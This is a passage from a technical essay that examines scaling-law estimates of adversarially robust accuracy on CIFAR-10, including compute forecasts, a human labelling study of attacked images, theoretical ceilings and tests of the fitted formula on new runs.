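$$\text{robust accuracy (percent)} \approx 89.8 - 12.0 \left(\frac{\text{FLOPs}}{10^{21}}\right)^{-0.117}$$

### Accuracy at each budget

With a budget of 10^24 FLOPs, the product of parameters and images is 10^24 / 7,822 = 1.28 × 10^20. Under that constraint, the loss is lowest at 3.29 billion parameters and 38.8 billion images. The model term is then 6.69 / (3.29 × 10^9)^0.24 = 0.0348, and the data term is 9.89 / (3.88 × 10^10)^0.23 = 0.0363. Adding the floor of 0.48 gives a loss of 0.551, which the line converts to 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.551 = 0.844, or 84.4 percent.

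The next table repeats this for other budgets. Its last column gives the accuracy for DG images, the best Bartoldson and colleagues had, with the split adjusted for those images.

| FLOPs | Parameters (FID 0) | Images (FID 0) | Reducible loss (FID 0) | Accuracy, FID 0 | Accuracy, DG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 112 million | 1.1 billion | 0.160 | 77.8 | 73.3 |
| 10^22 | 346 million | 3.7 billion | 0.122 | 80.6 | 75.7 |
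| 10^24 | 3.3 billion | 39 billion | 0.071 | 84.4 | 79.1 |
| 10^26 | 31 billion | 410 billion | 0.041 | 86.7 | 81.0 |
| 10^28 | 300 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.024 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| 10^30 | 2.8 trillion | 45 trillion | 0.014 | 88.7 | 82.8 |
| Unlimited | | | 0 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

All of these are PGD-40 accuracies. Only one figure allows a direct check of the constants. Bartoldson and colleagues list a loss of 0.53 at 10^25 FLOPs for an FID of 0, and the calculation gives 0.534.

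The first tenfold increase in compute adds 2.8 points, and the last, from 10^29 to 10^30, adds 0.3. In the pure power law of Debenedetti and colleagues, the gains grow with each tenfold increase.

The record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, using about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOPs. The original Llama-7B, a small language model from 2023, took about 4 × 10^22 FLOPs, if it trained on a trillion tokens as Bartoldson and colleagues assume. The fit predicts that this much compute would give 82 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perfect images and 77 percent with DG images. So a run about 30 times as large as the record one, which a well-funded laboratory could have paid for in 2023, would improve on it by only a few points.

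Approach 3 is slightly less favourable. Its constants at an FID of 0 give an exponent of 0.115 and a robust accuracy of about 76 percent at 10^21 FLOPs and 86 percent at 10^30.

### The estimate of 10^30 FLOPs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. By their estimate, this would take 25,000 top chips (Nvidia's H100 or AMD's MI300) about 3,000 years.

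The figure of 3,000 years is based on the chips running at their rated peak speed in TF32, a reduced-precision number format that Nvidia's chips use for training. An H100's rated peak in TF32 is about 495 trillion operations per second, so 25,000 of them perform 1.24 × 10^19 operations per second and would take 8.1 × 10^10 seconds, or about 2,600 years, to perform 10^30 operations. The difference between 2,600 and 3,000 years is within the rounding of "roughly 10^30".

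Training in practice reaches only a fraction of a chip's rated peak speed. The previous record network, from Wang and colleagues, took 2.1 × 10^20 FLOPs and about 2,650 Nvidia A100-hours to train. That is 22 trillion operations per second, a seventh of the A100's TF32 peak of 156 trillion. At the same efficiency, 25,000 H100s would need about 18,000 years.

The fitted curve does not reach human performance at any compute budget, even allowing for rounding in the constants. Estimated human accuracy is 90.46 percent, which on the fitted line would require a loss of 0.471, below the floor of 0.48. The human estimate also comes from AutoAttack images, and on that scale the curve's 88.7 percent at 10^30 FLOPs would be nearer 87.7 percent.

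In the fit, 10^30 FLOPs gives an accuracy about 1 point below the ceiling. How close counts as reaching the ceiling is a judgment call, and the compute needed depends heavily on it. Coming within 2 points takes 4 × 10^27 FLOPs, within 1 point 1.5 × 10^30, and within half a point 6 × 10^32. Each halving of the remaining distance multiplies the compute by 365.

### Comparison with the largest training runs of 2026

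The largest training runs are for language models. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest run whose compute it could estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports a more recent New York Times count of nearly 10^27 calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The 10^30 estimate is about a thousand times that count.

A thousandfold increase in training compute is closer than it was when the forecast appeared. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years, so the first run of 10^30 FLOPs would come around early 2031. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for growth is four to six times a year, which would put the date between mid-2030 and late 2031.

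The trend may not last that long. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* projected that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOPs, a fifth of the compute needed, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It expected electrical power to be the first constraint and chip production the second. Fivefold yearly growth from 10^27 would reach about three times that projection in late 2030. A forum forecast, *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), projects that pretraining compute will grow only 11-fold between 2028 and 2031, or about 2.2 times a year. If the fivefold trend holds until 2028 and then slows to that pace, training runs would not reach the needed compute until about 2033.

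The compute can also be measured by how many years a fleet of chips would take to perform it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, and rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second. That is four times its TF32 speed, so the two columns of years in the next table show how much the number format alone can change the result. The TF32 column is approximate for fleets that include other chips.

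| Fleet, in H100 equivalents | Years for 10^30 FLOPs, 8-bit peak | Years, TF32 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000, as in the 2024 estimate | 640 | 2,600 |
| 1.5 million, the largest known data center in November 2026 | 11 | 43 |
| 3.7 million, expected at Meta's Hyperion site by January 2028 | 4.3 | 17 |
| 15 million, all deliveries worldwide up to late 2025 | 1.1 | 4.3 |

The two data-center figures come from Epoch AI's trends page, and the worldwide total comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Even if they ran constantly at their peak 8-bit speed, all the AI chips delivered by late 2025 would together have to work on this one image classifier for more than a year.

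Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one Amazon site built for Anthropic at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100 equivalents, or $50,000 each. At an H100's peak 8-bit speed, 10^30 FLOPs takes 16 million H100-years. Running continuously for five years, 3.2 million chips could do the job, at a cost of roughly $160 billion excluding electricity. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. Five more years of that growth would reduce the cost to about $22 billion for chips bought in 2031.

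Laboratories might spend this much on language models, which they can sell for many kinds of work, but here the money would buy a network that sorts 32 by 32 pixel images into ten classes and misclassifies one in nine attacked images. The network would have 2.8 trillion parameters, and classifying one image would take 0.8 quadrillion operations, or nearly half a second of an H100's peak output. The training set of 45 trillion images would fill about 140 petabytes uncompressed, and the images would need an FID of 0, which no generator has achieved. With DG images, the same budget would give 82.8 percent accuracy on attacked images.

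Almost all the benefit also comes earlier. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would reach 87.4 percent on perfect images, and the next thousandfold increase would add 1.3 points. If a university group's budget were fixed and cheaper chips let it buy 49 percent more compute each year, it would need nearly six years to get ten times the compute and about half a century to go from 10^21 to 10^30 FLOPs.

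### Cheaper attacks

Each training image takes 27 forward passes, and 21 of them go to the attack. An attack that took no compute would therefore cut training compute by a factor of 4.5. Under the fit, this would add 1.9 points at 10^21 FLOPs and 0.2 points at 10^30. The gain from any constant-factor saving shrinks as the curve flattens.

The simplest way to save is to take one large attack step instead of ten small ones, which lowers the count from 27 passes to 9. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this, moving every colour value by the full limit at once. The danger is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the one-step attack and loses its resistance to every stronger one. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares FGSM with three repaired versions on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-10 and three runs per setting. RS-FGSM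 starts from a random point, N-FGSM adds noise, and the proposed method, ℓᵖ-FGSM, changes the norm that shapes the step and adds no noise. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies:

| Attacker's limit (steps out of 255) | FGSM | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM | ℓᵖ-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| 4 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 25.9 |

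At the usual perturbation limit of 8, plain FGSM training produces a network with 84.9 percent clean accuracy and no robustness. The best one-step method avoids this collapse, but its network scores 51.3 percent against PGD with 50 steps and only 42.4 percent under AutoAttack. That 9-point gap is about three times what Croce and Hein typically found for adversarially trained models, so PGD overstates this network's robustness. At 10^21 FLOPs, the threefold saving in compute is equivalent to only 1.5 points of accuracy, so one-step training is worthwhile there only if it loses less than that.

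Another option is to keep the strong attack but apply it to fewer images. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) tests two ways of choosing them. One picks images close to the network's decision boundary, where a small change is most likely to flip the answer. The other, gradient matching, picks the images that matter most to the optimisation. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, both reached robustness comparable to full PGD training with as little as a third of the adversarial computation. If that means 7 attack passes instead of 21, the total falls from 27 passes to 13, a factor of about 2.1. Under the fit, this adds 1 point of accuracy at 10^21 FLOPs and less than 0.1 point at 10^30.

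### Better images and other networks

Better images save far more compute than more efficient attacks do. At 10^21 FLOPs, perfect images (FID 0) give 77.8 percent robust accuracy, and matching that with DG images takes about 125 times the compute. No amount of compute is enough to reach 84 percent with DG images, because their ceiling is 83.7 percent. The 125-fold saving assumes the fitted effect of FID holds all the way down to 0.

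Changes to the network have had smaller measured effects. Bartoldson and colleagues note that Peng and colleagues raised the earlier record from 70.69 to 71.07 percent by modifying the WideResNet design. By the fitted curve for DG images, achieving the same gain through compute alone would take about 30 percent more of it. Huang and colleagues gained 2 points by redistributing depth and width. If that gain carried over to networks trained on so many images, matching it through compute alone at 10^21 FLOPs would take nearly five times as much.

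These savings could perhaps be combined. Selecting images saves a factor of 2.1, a better balance of network and data saves 20 percent, and a better layout saves a factor of five, for a combined factor of about 12. That would reduce 10^30 FLOPs to about 8 × 10^28, still some 80 times the largest run of 2026. This overstates the saving, because the table's figures already assume the best balance of network and data.

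A better exponent would reduce the compute needed by much more. If robust training had the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 from 10^21 FLOPs onwards, with the same loss at that point and the same floor, it would reach 88.7 percent at about 8 × 10^27 FLOPs instead of 10^30. This reduction is more than a hundredfold and, unlike the reduction from a less compute-intensive attack, it grows with the compute budget. Bartoldson and colleagues call for prioritizing more efficient algorithms and better architectures over more scale. The methods with measured reductions so far lower the compute per image, and none of these studies reports a change in the exponent.

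## The human test of the ceiling

To test the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues had people label the attacked images that fooled their best network. If people cannot tell what such an image shows either, part of the network's error comes from the images, and no amount of compute will remove it. From the answers, they estimated that people would score 90.46 percent on the whole attacked test set, less than a point above the 89.8 percent at which the fitted curve levels off.

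### The labelling study

The network has a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent under AutoAttack, so it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team each labelled the attacked and original versions of these images, 5,258 images per person. They worked in batches of 100, at home or in the office over several days, using a web application that showed the attacked version first. For each image, they picked one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They had no training beyond short instructions, for example that pickup trucks count neither as automobiles nor as trucks. GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions as a fourth participant.

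The three people got an average of about 1,675 of the attacked images right, or 64 percent. GPT-4 got 1,160 right, or 44 percent. To turn these counts into scores for the full test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people and GPT-4 would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the network had withstood the attack:

$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} = 90.46\%, \qquad \frac{7371 + 1160}{10000} = 85.31\%$$

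GPT-4's score depends somewhat on the prompt. In a preliminary trial on some of the images, a prompt that mentioned possible attacks improved its performance by about 5 percent. The team kept the simpler prompt, partly because the human participants had not been given those details.

### Invalid images

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer shows the original object. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The 727 invalid images made up 28 percent of those that fooled the network and 7.3 percent of the test set.

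For 39 percent of the invalid images, about 280, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive. The attack added features of a bird, a deer or a dog that the original photograph lacks, and it made one horse look like a dog. The other invalid images are ambiguous and show nothing clearly.

Without the 727 images, the network's score rises to 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49 percent, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46 percent. The rule itself causes part of the rise for people, because it removes images they mostly got wrong and then scores the same people on the rest. Based on the published figures, the average person got about 14 percent of the removed images right, little better than guessing among ten classes.

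The count of 727 could be too low or too high. If an attacked image could pass for any of three animals and all four participants guess at random among them, at least two will be right 41 percent of the time, and the image will count as valid. But the rule doesn't account for whether people recognised the original photograph, so an image can count as invalid because the photograph itself was unclear.

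Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. That would make the scores easier to interpret, but the 727 images come from an attack on one network. The same attack on another network would alter the photographs differently and make a different set invalid, so people might have to label images again for each new record-setting network.

### Errors people make without an attack

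The 9.54 points that people fall short of 100 percent include mistakes they would have made on the original photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues plotted each participant's accuracy on the attacked images against their accuracy on the originals. They report that accuracy fell by 25 percent on average and by at least 21 percent for every participant. A 25 percent drop could mean 25 percentage points or a quarter of the original accuracy, so the next table shows both calculations.

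| | 25 percentage points | A quarter of the original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 2,629 originals | 88.7 percent | 85.0 percent |
| Originals mislabelled per person | 297 | 396 |
| Share of the shortfall from those mistakes | 3.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Share added by the attack | 6.6 points | 5.6 points |

So about a third of the shortfall, or a little more, is not caused by the attack. A human estimate that counted only the errors the attack adds would be about 94 percent instead of 90.46.

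Unsurprisingly, people struggle with some of these originals, since the 2,629 include the photographs hardest to classify. The network misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 test images without any attack. AutoAttack normally returns such images unaltered, so unless the team attacked them separately, nearly a quarter of the "attacked" images were the original photographs.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measured how much people disagree about the unaltered test images. They used CIFAR-10H, a dataset of labels that many people gave to each of the 10,000 images, and scored each image as

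$$1 - p_{\text{assigned}} + p_{\text{best other}}$$

where the two terms p are the shares of people who chose the official label and the most popular alternative. An image on which everyone agrees with the official label scores 0, and one on which everyone agrees on a different label scores 2. About 2 percent of the images, or 200, score above 0.7. Zhang and Evans also write that some 400 images score above 1.2, which cannot be right if only 200 exceed 0.7.

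They then had an adversarially trained network abstain on those 2 percent, which raised its robust accuracy from 59.5 percent to 60.4 percent on the rest. The increase would have been to 60.7 percent if the network had failed on every disputed image, so it was failing on most of them. The same is probably true of the best network, in which case most of the disputed images are among the 2,629 that people labelled.

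### Two figures near 90 percent

The human estimate could hardly have been far from the fitted ceiling, though Bartoldson and colleagues take their closeness as support for both. The estimate assumes that people label 7,371 of the 10,000 images correctly, so it cannot be lower than 73.71 percent. It falls within 2 percentage points of the fitted 89.8 percent if people label between 54 and 69 percent of the other images correctly.

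The estimate also depends on which network the attack targets. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs to disrupt the answers of several networks and showed them to 119 online participants. Alterations designed to fool an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but alterations of the same size designed to fool an adversarially trained network changed about 90 percent of people's answers.

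The 90.46 percent estimate describes people's performance on images made to fool one particular network. If Bartoldson and colleagues had attacked an ordinary network, the attack would have fooled it on practically every image, but people would have recognised almost all of the images as easily as the originals. The human estimate would then have been 96 or 97 percent on the same assumptions. Attacks on a more robust network might mislead people more often and lower the estimate.

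Bartoldson and colleagues tested people only on images altered to fool a network. Robust accuracy, however, counts an image as wrong if any permitted alteration causes an error. They say in a footnote that their figures do not show how people would perform under an attack designed to fool people. Such an attack would presumably cause more errors, so human robust accuracy, as defined for networks, is lower than 90.46 percent.

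The estimate is also too high because it assumes that people get the other 7,371 images right. If they mislabelled 2 percent of those, the estimate would fall to 89.0 percent, and if they mislabelled 5 percent, it would fall to 86.8 percent. Only three people were tested, all of whom knew CIFAR-10 well, and members of the public might do worse. The team has put some of the images into a public online quiz so that others can add to the estimate.

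The fitted figure is no more reliable, since it assumes training images with an FID of 0. The study is good evidence that attacks within the limit spoil some images, perhaps 6 or 7 percent of the test set for this network. It provides very little evidence about whether the loss floor in the formula is correct.

### Attacks that change what an image shows

The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that no permitted alteration changes an image's correct label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied what happens when that assumption fails. They looked for alterations that change what people see in an image but leave the network's answer the same, and called the altered images invariance-based adversarial examples.

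A simple case is a network for handwritten digits that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above one half. Most pixels in these images are already nearly black or nearly white, so an attacker has to change them by almost half the brightness range to have any effect. This makes the network extremely robust in the usual sense. But an attacker can lighten or darken many pixels without crossing the threshold until people see a 4 instead of a 1, and the network will still classify the image as a 1.

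Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, stated the problem in general terms. For an image x with label y, they define the smallest alteration that makes people see another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\,\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\,\}$$

Here O is the label people would give, and ⊥ means that the image shows no recognisable class. If the attacker's limit is below ε*(x), the original label stays correct or the image becomes unrecognisable, but above ε*(x) the attacker can turn the image into an example of another class. The robustness test still scores answers against the original label, so it then counts a network as robust for wrongly keeping that label and as fooled for correctly giving the new one.

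To test this on MNIST, the researchers took a digit, found the closest match among rotated, shifted and resized training images of other digits, and changed the original to look as much like that match as the limit allowed. They also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Limit (share of the brightness range) | Digits that changed label for people |
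|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0.3 | 21 percent |
| Automatic | 0.4 | 37 percent |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26 percent |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88 percent |

One of the tested networks is mathematically proven to keep the correct label on 87 percent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but the network is often wrong about what the altered digits show. Networks trained against larger changes did worse on this test than those trained against smaller ones.

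These experiments allowed changes of up to 77 and 102 steps out of 255, about ten times the CIFAR-10 limit of 8. For CIFAR-10 itself, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25 steps can reliably fool people and that changes of 32 steps can blend one class into another. Both are at least three times the limit. Gaziv and colleagues also allowed large changes, which would come to about 20 steps per colour value if spread evenly over all the pixels. Their participants saw each image for only a fifth of a second, although viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds gave similar results. The 727 invalid images are therefore the most direct evidence here that changes of at most 8 steps can alter what some photographs show.

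A CIFAR-10 network could in principle score well above the human level of about 90 percent, because developers train networks to give the original label on attacked images, whatever those images look like to people. The MNIST network gave the original label on 96 percent of digits, many of which people read differently. A CIFAR-10 network that did the same would have to answer "horse" for pictures that people see as dogs, so a score far above the human one would be a reason to distrust the benchmark.

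Bartoldson and colleagues want attacks that produce only valid images. The obvious way to do this is to use a measure of distance under which every image of the same class is closer to the original than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as classification, because anyone who had one could classify a new image perfectly by finding its nearest labelled example. Human labelling avoids the problem but is slow and must be repeated for each attack.

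### How far apart the classes lie

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* makes the main argument against any limit. It proves that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust when classes are as far apart as the 54 steps it measured on CIFAR-10.

The proof builds a classifier that assigns each new image to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a test photograph by 8 steps, it is at most 8 steps from its own class, because the original photograph belongs to that class. It is at least 48 steps from every training photograph of another class, because the smallest distance between a test photograph and a training photograph of another class is 56. The classifier therefore chooses correctly, and it would do so for any change of less than 28 steps.

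However, this classifier must already know every member of each class, including the test photographs. A real classifier has only the training images, and a new picture of a frog may be closer to a training picture of a bird than to any training picture of a frog. *A Closer Look* notes that photographs of different classes might lie closer together in an unlimited supply of images, though too rarely to appear in the test set.

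The human study, in which a change of 8 steps could make a horse look like a dog, is also consistent with classes being at least 54 steps apart. The 54 steps are the distance between photographs in the collection, and a picture can look like a dog without being close to any of the dog photographs. Even two photographs of the same dog can differ by 200 steps at a single pixel. Gaziv and colleagues found the same thing with a different measure of distance. Typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 units apart, but after alterations of only 30 units, people chose the experimenters' target category 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance.

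The experiments in *A Closer Look* suggest that the main obstacle for networks is generalisation, or how well what they learn carries over to new images. A network trained with a strong TRADES penalty on CIFAR-10 withstood a 10-step PGD attack on 91 percent of its training images but only 49 percent of test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed that gap from 43 points to 26 and raised the test figure to 52 percent. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly argues that robust classifiers which generalise well exist but are hard to learn, and it stresses the amount of training data. If so, better data or methods could reduce most of the present shortfall, and invalid images would matter only near the top of the scale.

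### Other estimates of an upper limit

Other researchers have tried to calculate a limit without training networks or asking people about attacked images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced the method behind the first estimate of how fast errors spread on CIFAR-10, and found a large gap between the calculated limits and the robustness of the best networks of the time. The method lets the imaginary classifier put its errors anywhere, even on photographs everyone finds easy.

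Zhang and Evans restricted their search to errors on images that people find hard. The images that networks on RobustBench misclassify have an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set, so the search included only sets of errors with an average of at least 0.17. This lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90 to about 82 percent for classifiers with at least 8 percent clean error.

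That would put the ceiling well below both the human estimate and the fitted one, but the figure is less strict than it seems. The search looks for the set of errors that exposes the fewest other images. A hypothetical classifier could achieve the result for any set the search finds, so a better search can only raise the limit. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* raised the 2019 estimate by searching a different family of sets. The condition of 8 percent clean error also excludes the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which has 6.3 percent.

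Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, get a much lower limit of 67.49 percent. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can have when some inputs could belong to more than one class. If an unclear photograph shows a cat six times out of ten and a dog otherwise, even a perfect classifier will be wrong about it 40 percent of the time. Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness raises this error. A robust classifier must give an image's label to all of its neighbours within the attacker's perturbation limit, and where neighbourhoods of different classes overlap, the labels conflict. This requirement amounts to blurring each class's distribution by the size of the perturbation limit, and they prove that blurring can never lower the Bayes error.

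The theory is sound, but the ceiling it gives is hard to accept. It applies to certified accuracy, which counts only images for which a proof of robustness exists, and the best certified result the paper cites is 62.84 percent. But the derivation covers every possible classifier, certified or not, and the best networks already score above 73 percent under AutoAttack with a limit of 8 steps. They would score at least as high with a smaller limit. Either better attacks will cut those scores by more than 6 points, or the ceiling is too low.

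The limit is probably too low, because it depends on an estimate of how the classes are distributed. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known image and adds up the bumps. CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images per class in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the result depends heavily on the width of the bumps. Actual training photographs from different classes are too far apart for their 8-step neighbourhoods to overlap, so the conflict between labels comes from the bumps. Zhang and Sun also prove a bound that needs only the ordinary Bayes error. For ten classes, the error under attack must be at least 10/9 of the Bayes error. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100 percent, so the Bayes error is close to zero and the bound rules out almost nothing.

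## Testing the fit on runs it had not seen

A formula with seven constants can fit the runs used to set those constants and still predict new ones poorly. Bartoldson and colleagues tested Approach 2 on image sources they had kept out of the fit, then used the fitted formulas to choose settings for larger runs. Other groups have since trained different kinds of network on the same task.

### Two held-out image sources

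The held-out images came from EDM with 6 steps and from PFGM++. The eight network sizes were the same as in the fit, and the dataset sizes were among those already used, so only the images were new.

The PFGM++ test was easy to pass because its images have an FID of 1.76, close to the 1.65 of the DG images used to fit the main constants. For the largest network on 100 million images, the formula predicts a loss of 0.733 with PFGM++ and 0.731 with DG, a difference of about 0.2 points of robust accuracy. Reusing the DG prediction would have worked almost as well. The result does show that two generators built on different equations give similar robustness at similar FIDs, which was not true of the GANs that Sehwag and colleagues tested.

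EDM with 6 steps is a harder case, because its FID of 14.26 is about twice the worst FID used in the fit. For the largest network on 30 million of these images, Approach 2 predicts a loss of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the same number of DG images. Bartoldson and colleagues report a good match. Approach 3, which they fit to these runs, gives 0.94 for the same run. If Approach 3 describes the run correctly, Approach 2's prediction was about 5 percent too low, although rounding in Approach 3's published constants could explain much of the gap.

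### Five runs chosen with the fit

Bartoldson and colleagues then trained five more networks, with sizes between the optimal sizes that at least two of their approaches gave. They trained each on 150 to 500 million images, while no run in the original grid had used more than 100 million. In four of the five runs, one image in eight was a real CIFAR-10 photograph.

The largest run, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters trained on 500 million images, is an example of how to calculate a prediction. At an FID of 1.65, the model term is 6.69 / (3.66 × 10^8)^0.24 = 0.059, the data term is 7.53 / (5 × 10^8)^0.23 = 0.075, and the floor is 0.561. These add up to a loss of 0.695. The linear fit converts this to 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.695 = 0.736, or 73.6 percent accuracy under PGD-40.

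The next table does the same for three of the other new runs and for the earlier record of Wang and colleagues, whose images had an FID of 1.82. The last column adds one point to the AutoAttack score to make it comparable with the prediction. The score for WideResNet-82-12 is listed in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026).

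| Network | Parameters (millions) | Images seen (millions) | FLOPs | Real photographs | Predicted, PGD-40 | Measured, AutoAttack | Measured, plus 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (earlier record) | 267 | 100 | 2.1 × 10^20 | yes | 70.5 | 70.69 | 71.7 |
| WideResNet-82-12 | 178 | 150 | 2.1 × 10^20 | yes | 71.0 | 71.41 | 72.4 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 | 349 | 2.2 × 10^20 | yes | 71.2 | 71.59 | 72.6 |
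| WideResNet-82-16 | 316 | 300 | 7.4 × 10^20 | no | 72.8 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 | 500 | 1.4 × 10^21 | yes | 73.6 | 73.71 | 74.7 |

The fairest test is WideResNet-82-16, because it was trained only on synthetic images and used each of them once, like the runs in the fit. The prediction is within 0.1 points of the measured score, even though this run used three times as much compute as the largest run in the grid. That is closer than anyone should expect, since rounding in the published constants could move every prediction by up to a point. The test is independent only for Approach 2, because the fit for Approach 3 included a run on the same 300 million images, probably this one.

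The other four networks scored 1.1 to 1.4 points higher than predicted. All four trained partly on real photographs, which the formula does not cover. The run without photographs had no such gap. In the record run, each of the 50,000 photographs appeared about 1,250 times and each synthetic image about 1.5 times.

Adding real photographs also lowers the FID of the training set. With one real image in eight, the differences in mean and covariance between the training set and CIFAR-10 shrink by an eighth. FID grows roughly with the square of these differences, so it falls by about a quarter, from 1.65 to about 1.3. This raises the formula's prediction for the record run to 74.4 percent, close to the estimated 74.7. The agreement may be partly luck, because the formula treats every image as new, while the real photographs were repeated more than a thousand times.

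Differences between runs test the formula better than absolute scores do, because rounding shifts all the predictions by similar amounts. The formula predicts that WideResNet-82-8 will score 0.2 points above WideResNet-82-12 and 2.4 points below the record network. The measured differences are 0.2 and 2.1 points.

### A network from the dropped region

Bartoldson and colleagues dropped small networks trained on large sets of high-quality images from the fit, and WideResNet-82-8 is one of these networks. It has 79 million parameters and was trained on 4.4 images per parameter, compared with at most 1.7 in the runs they kept.

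It still did better than predicted, and by the same margin as WideResNet-82-12, which was trained on only 0.8 images per parameter. So there is no sign of underfitting at this size, and the problem may be limited to much smaller networks, such as the 6-million-parameter WideResNet-28-4, which was trained on up to 17 images per parameter in the grid. This result is the best evidence that the compute-optimal split holds outside the range of the fit, though it comes from one run.

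This result is weaker evidence that the earlier record network was too large. WideResNet-82-8 beat that network by 0.9 points with almost the same compute, and the formula predicts a gain of 0.7. But only about 0.4 points of the predicted gain come from the better split of compute, and about 0.3 come from better images. The new run also used 300 million different synthetic images, compared with 50 million for the old one, and the formula does not account for this difference.

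### Why the record run cannot confirm the ceiling

Approach 3 predicts 73.0 percent for the record run, which used the largest WideResNet anyone has trained on this task. This is only 0.6 points below Approach 2's prediction, even though the ceiling for DG images is 78.7 percent under Approach 3 and 83.7 percent under Approach 2. The uncertain benefit of the real photographs is larger than the difference between the two predictions.

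The new runs are good evidence for the slope of the curve up to about 10^21 FLOPs, where all the fitted formulas nearly agree, but they provide almost no evidence about where the curve levels off. A larger run would not help much with that unless it were much larger. Even at 10^22 FLOPs, seven times the compute of the record run, the best networks under the two approaches would score 75.7 and 74.7 percent on DG images, only one point apart.

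### Vision transformers

The formula describes only WideResNets. Wu and colleagues trained vision transformers of two sizes, ViT-B/2 (85 million parameters) and ViT-L/2 (302 million), with ten-step TRADES. The "2" means that each patch is 2 by 2 pixels, so a CIFAR-10 image becomes a sequence of 256 patches. The training data were the 50 million EDM images from the earlier record run, mixed with real photographs at a ratio of one real to four synthetic images.

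Parameter counts are misleading when comparing transformers with WideResNets. A transformer applies nearly all its parameters to every patch and to one extra summary token, about 257 times per image, while a WideResNet uses each parameter about 146 times on average. Wu and colleagues give 21.85 billion operations for one forward pass of ViT-B/2 and 38.81 billion for WideResNet-70-16, so ViT-B/2 uses more than half the compute with less than a third of the parameters. Scaling the ViT-B/2 figure by parameter count gives about 78 billion operations for ViT-L/2, twice as many as for WideResNet-70-16.

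The next table gives training compute estimated from these figures and the same 27 forward passes per training image. The last column gives the PGD-40 accuracy that Approach 2 predicts for a compute-optimal WideResNet with the same budget and EDM images. This prediction can be compared directly with an AutoAttack score because, for WideResNets trained partly on real photographs, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by a point and the photographs raise it by about a point. The measured AutoAttack scores for these models in the earlier table are only 0.1 to 0.4 points above the predictions.

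| Network | Images seen (millions) | FLOPs | AutoAttack accuracy | Predicted for a WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 100 | 1.2 × 10^20 | 71.31 | 70.0 |
| ViT-B/2 | 300 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 72.52 | 71.6 |
| ViT-L/2 | 100 | 4.2 × 10^20 | 72.17 | 71.8 |
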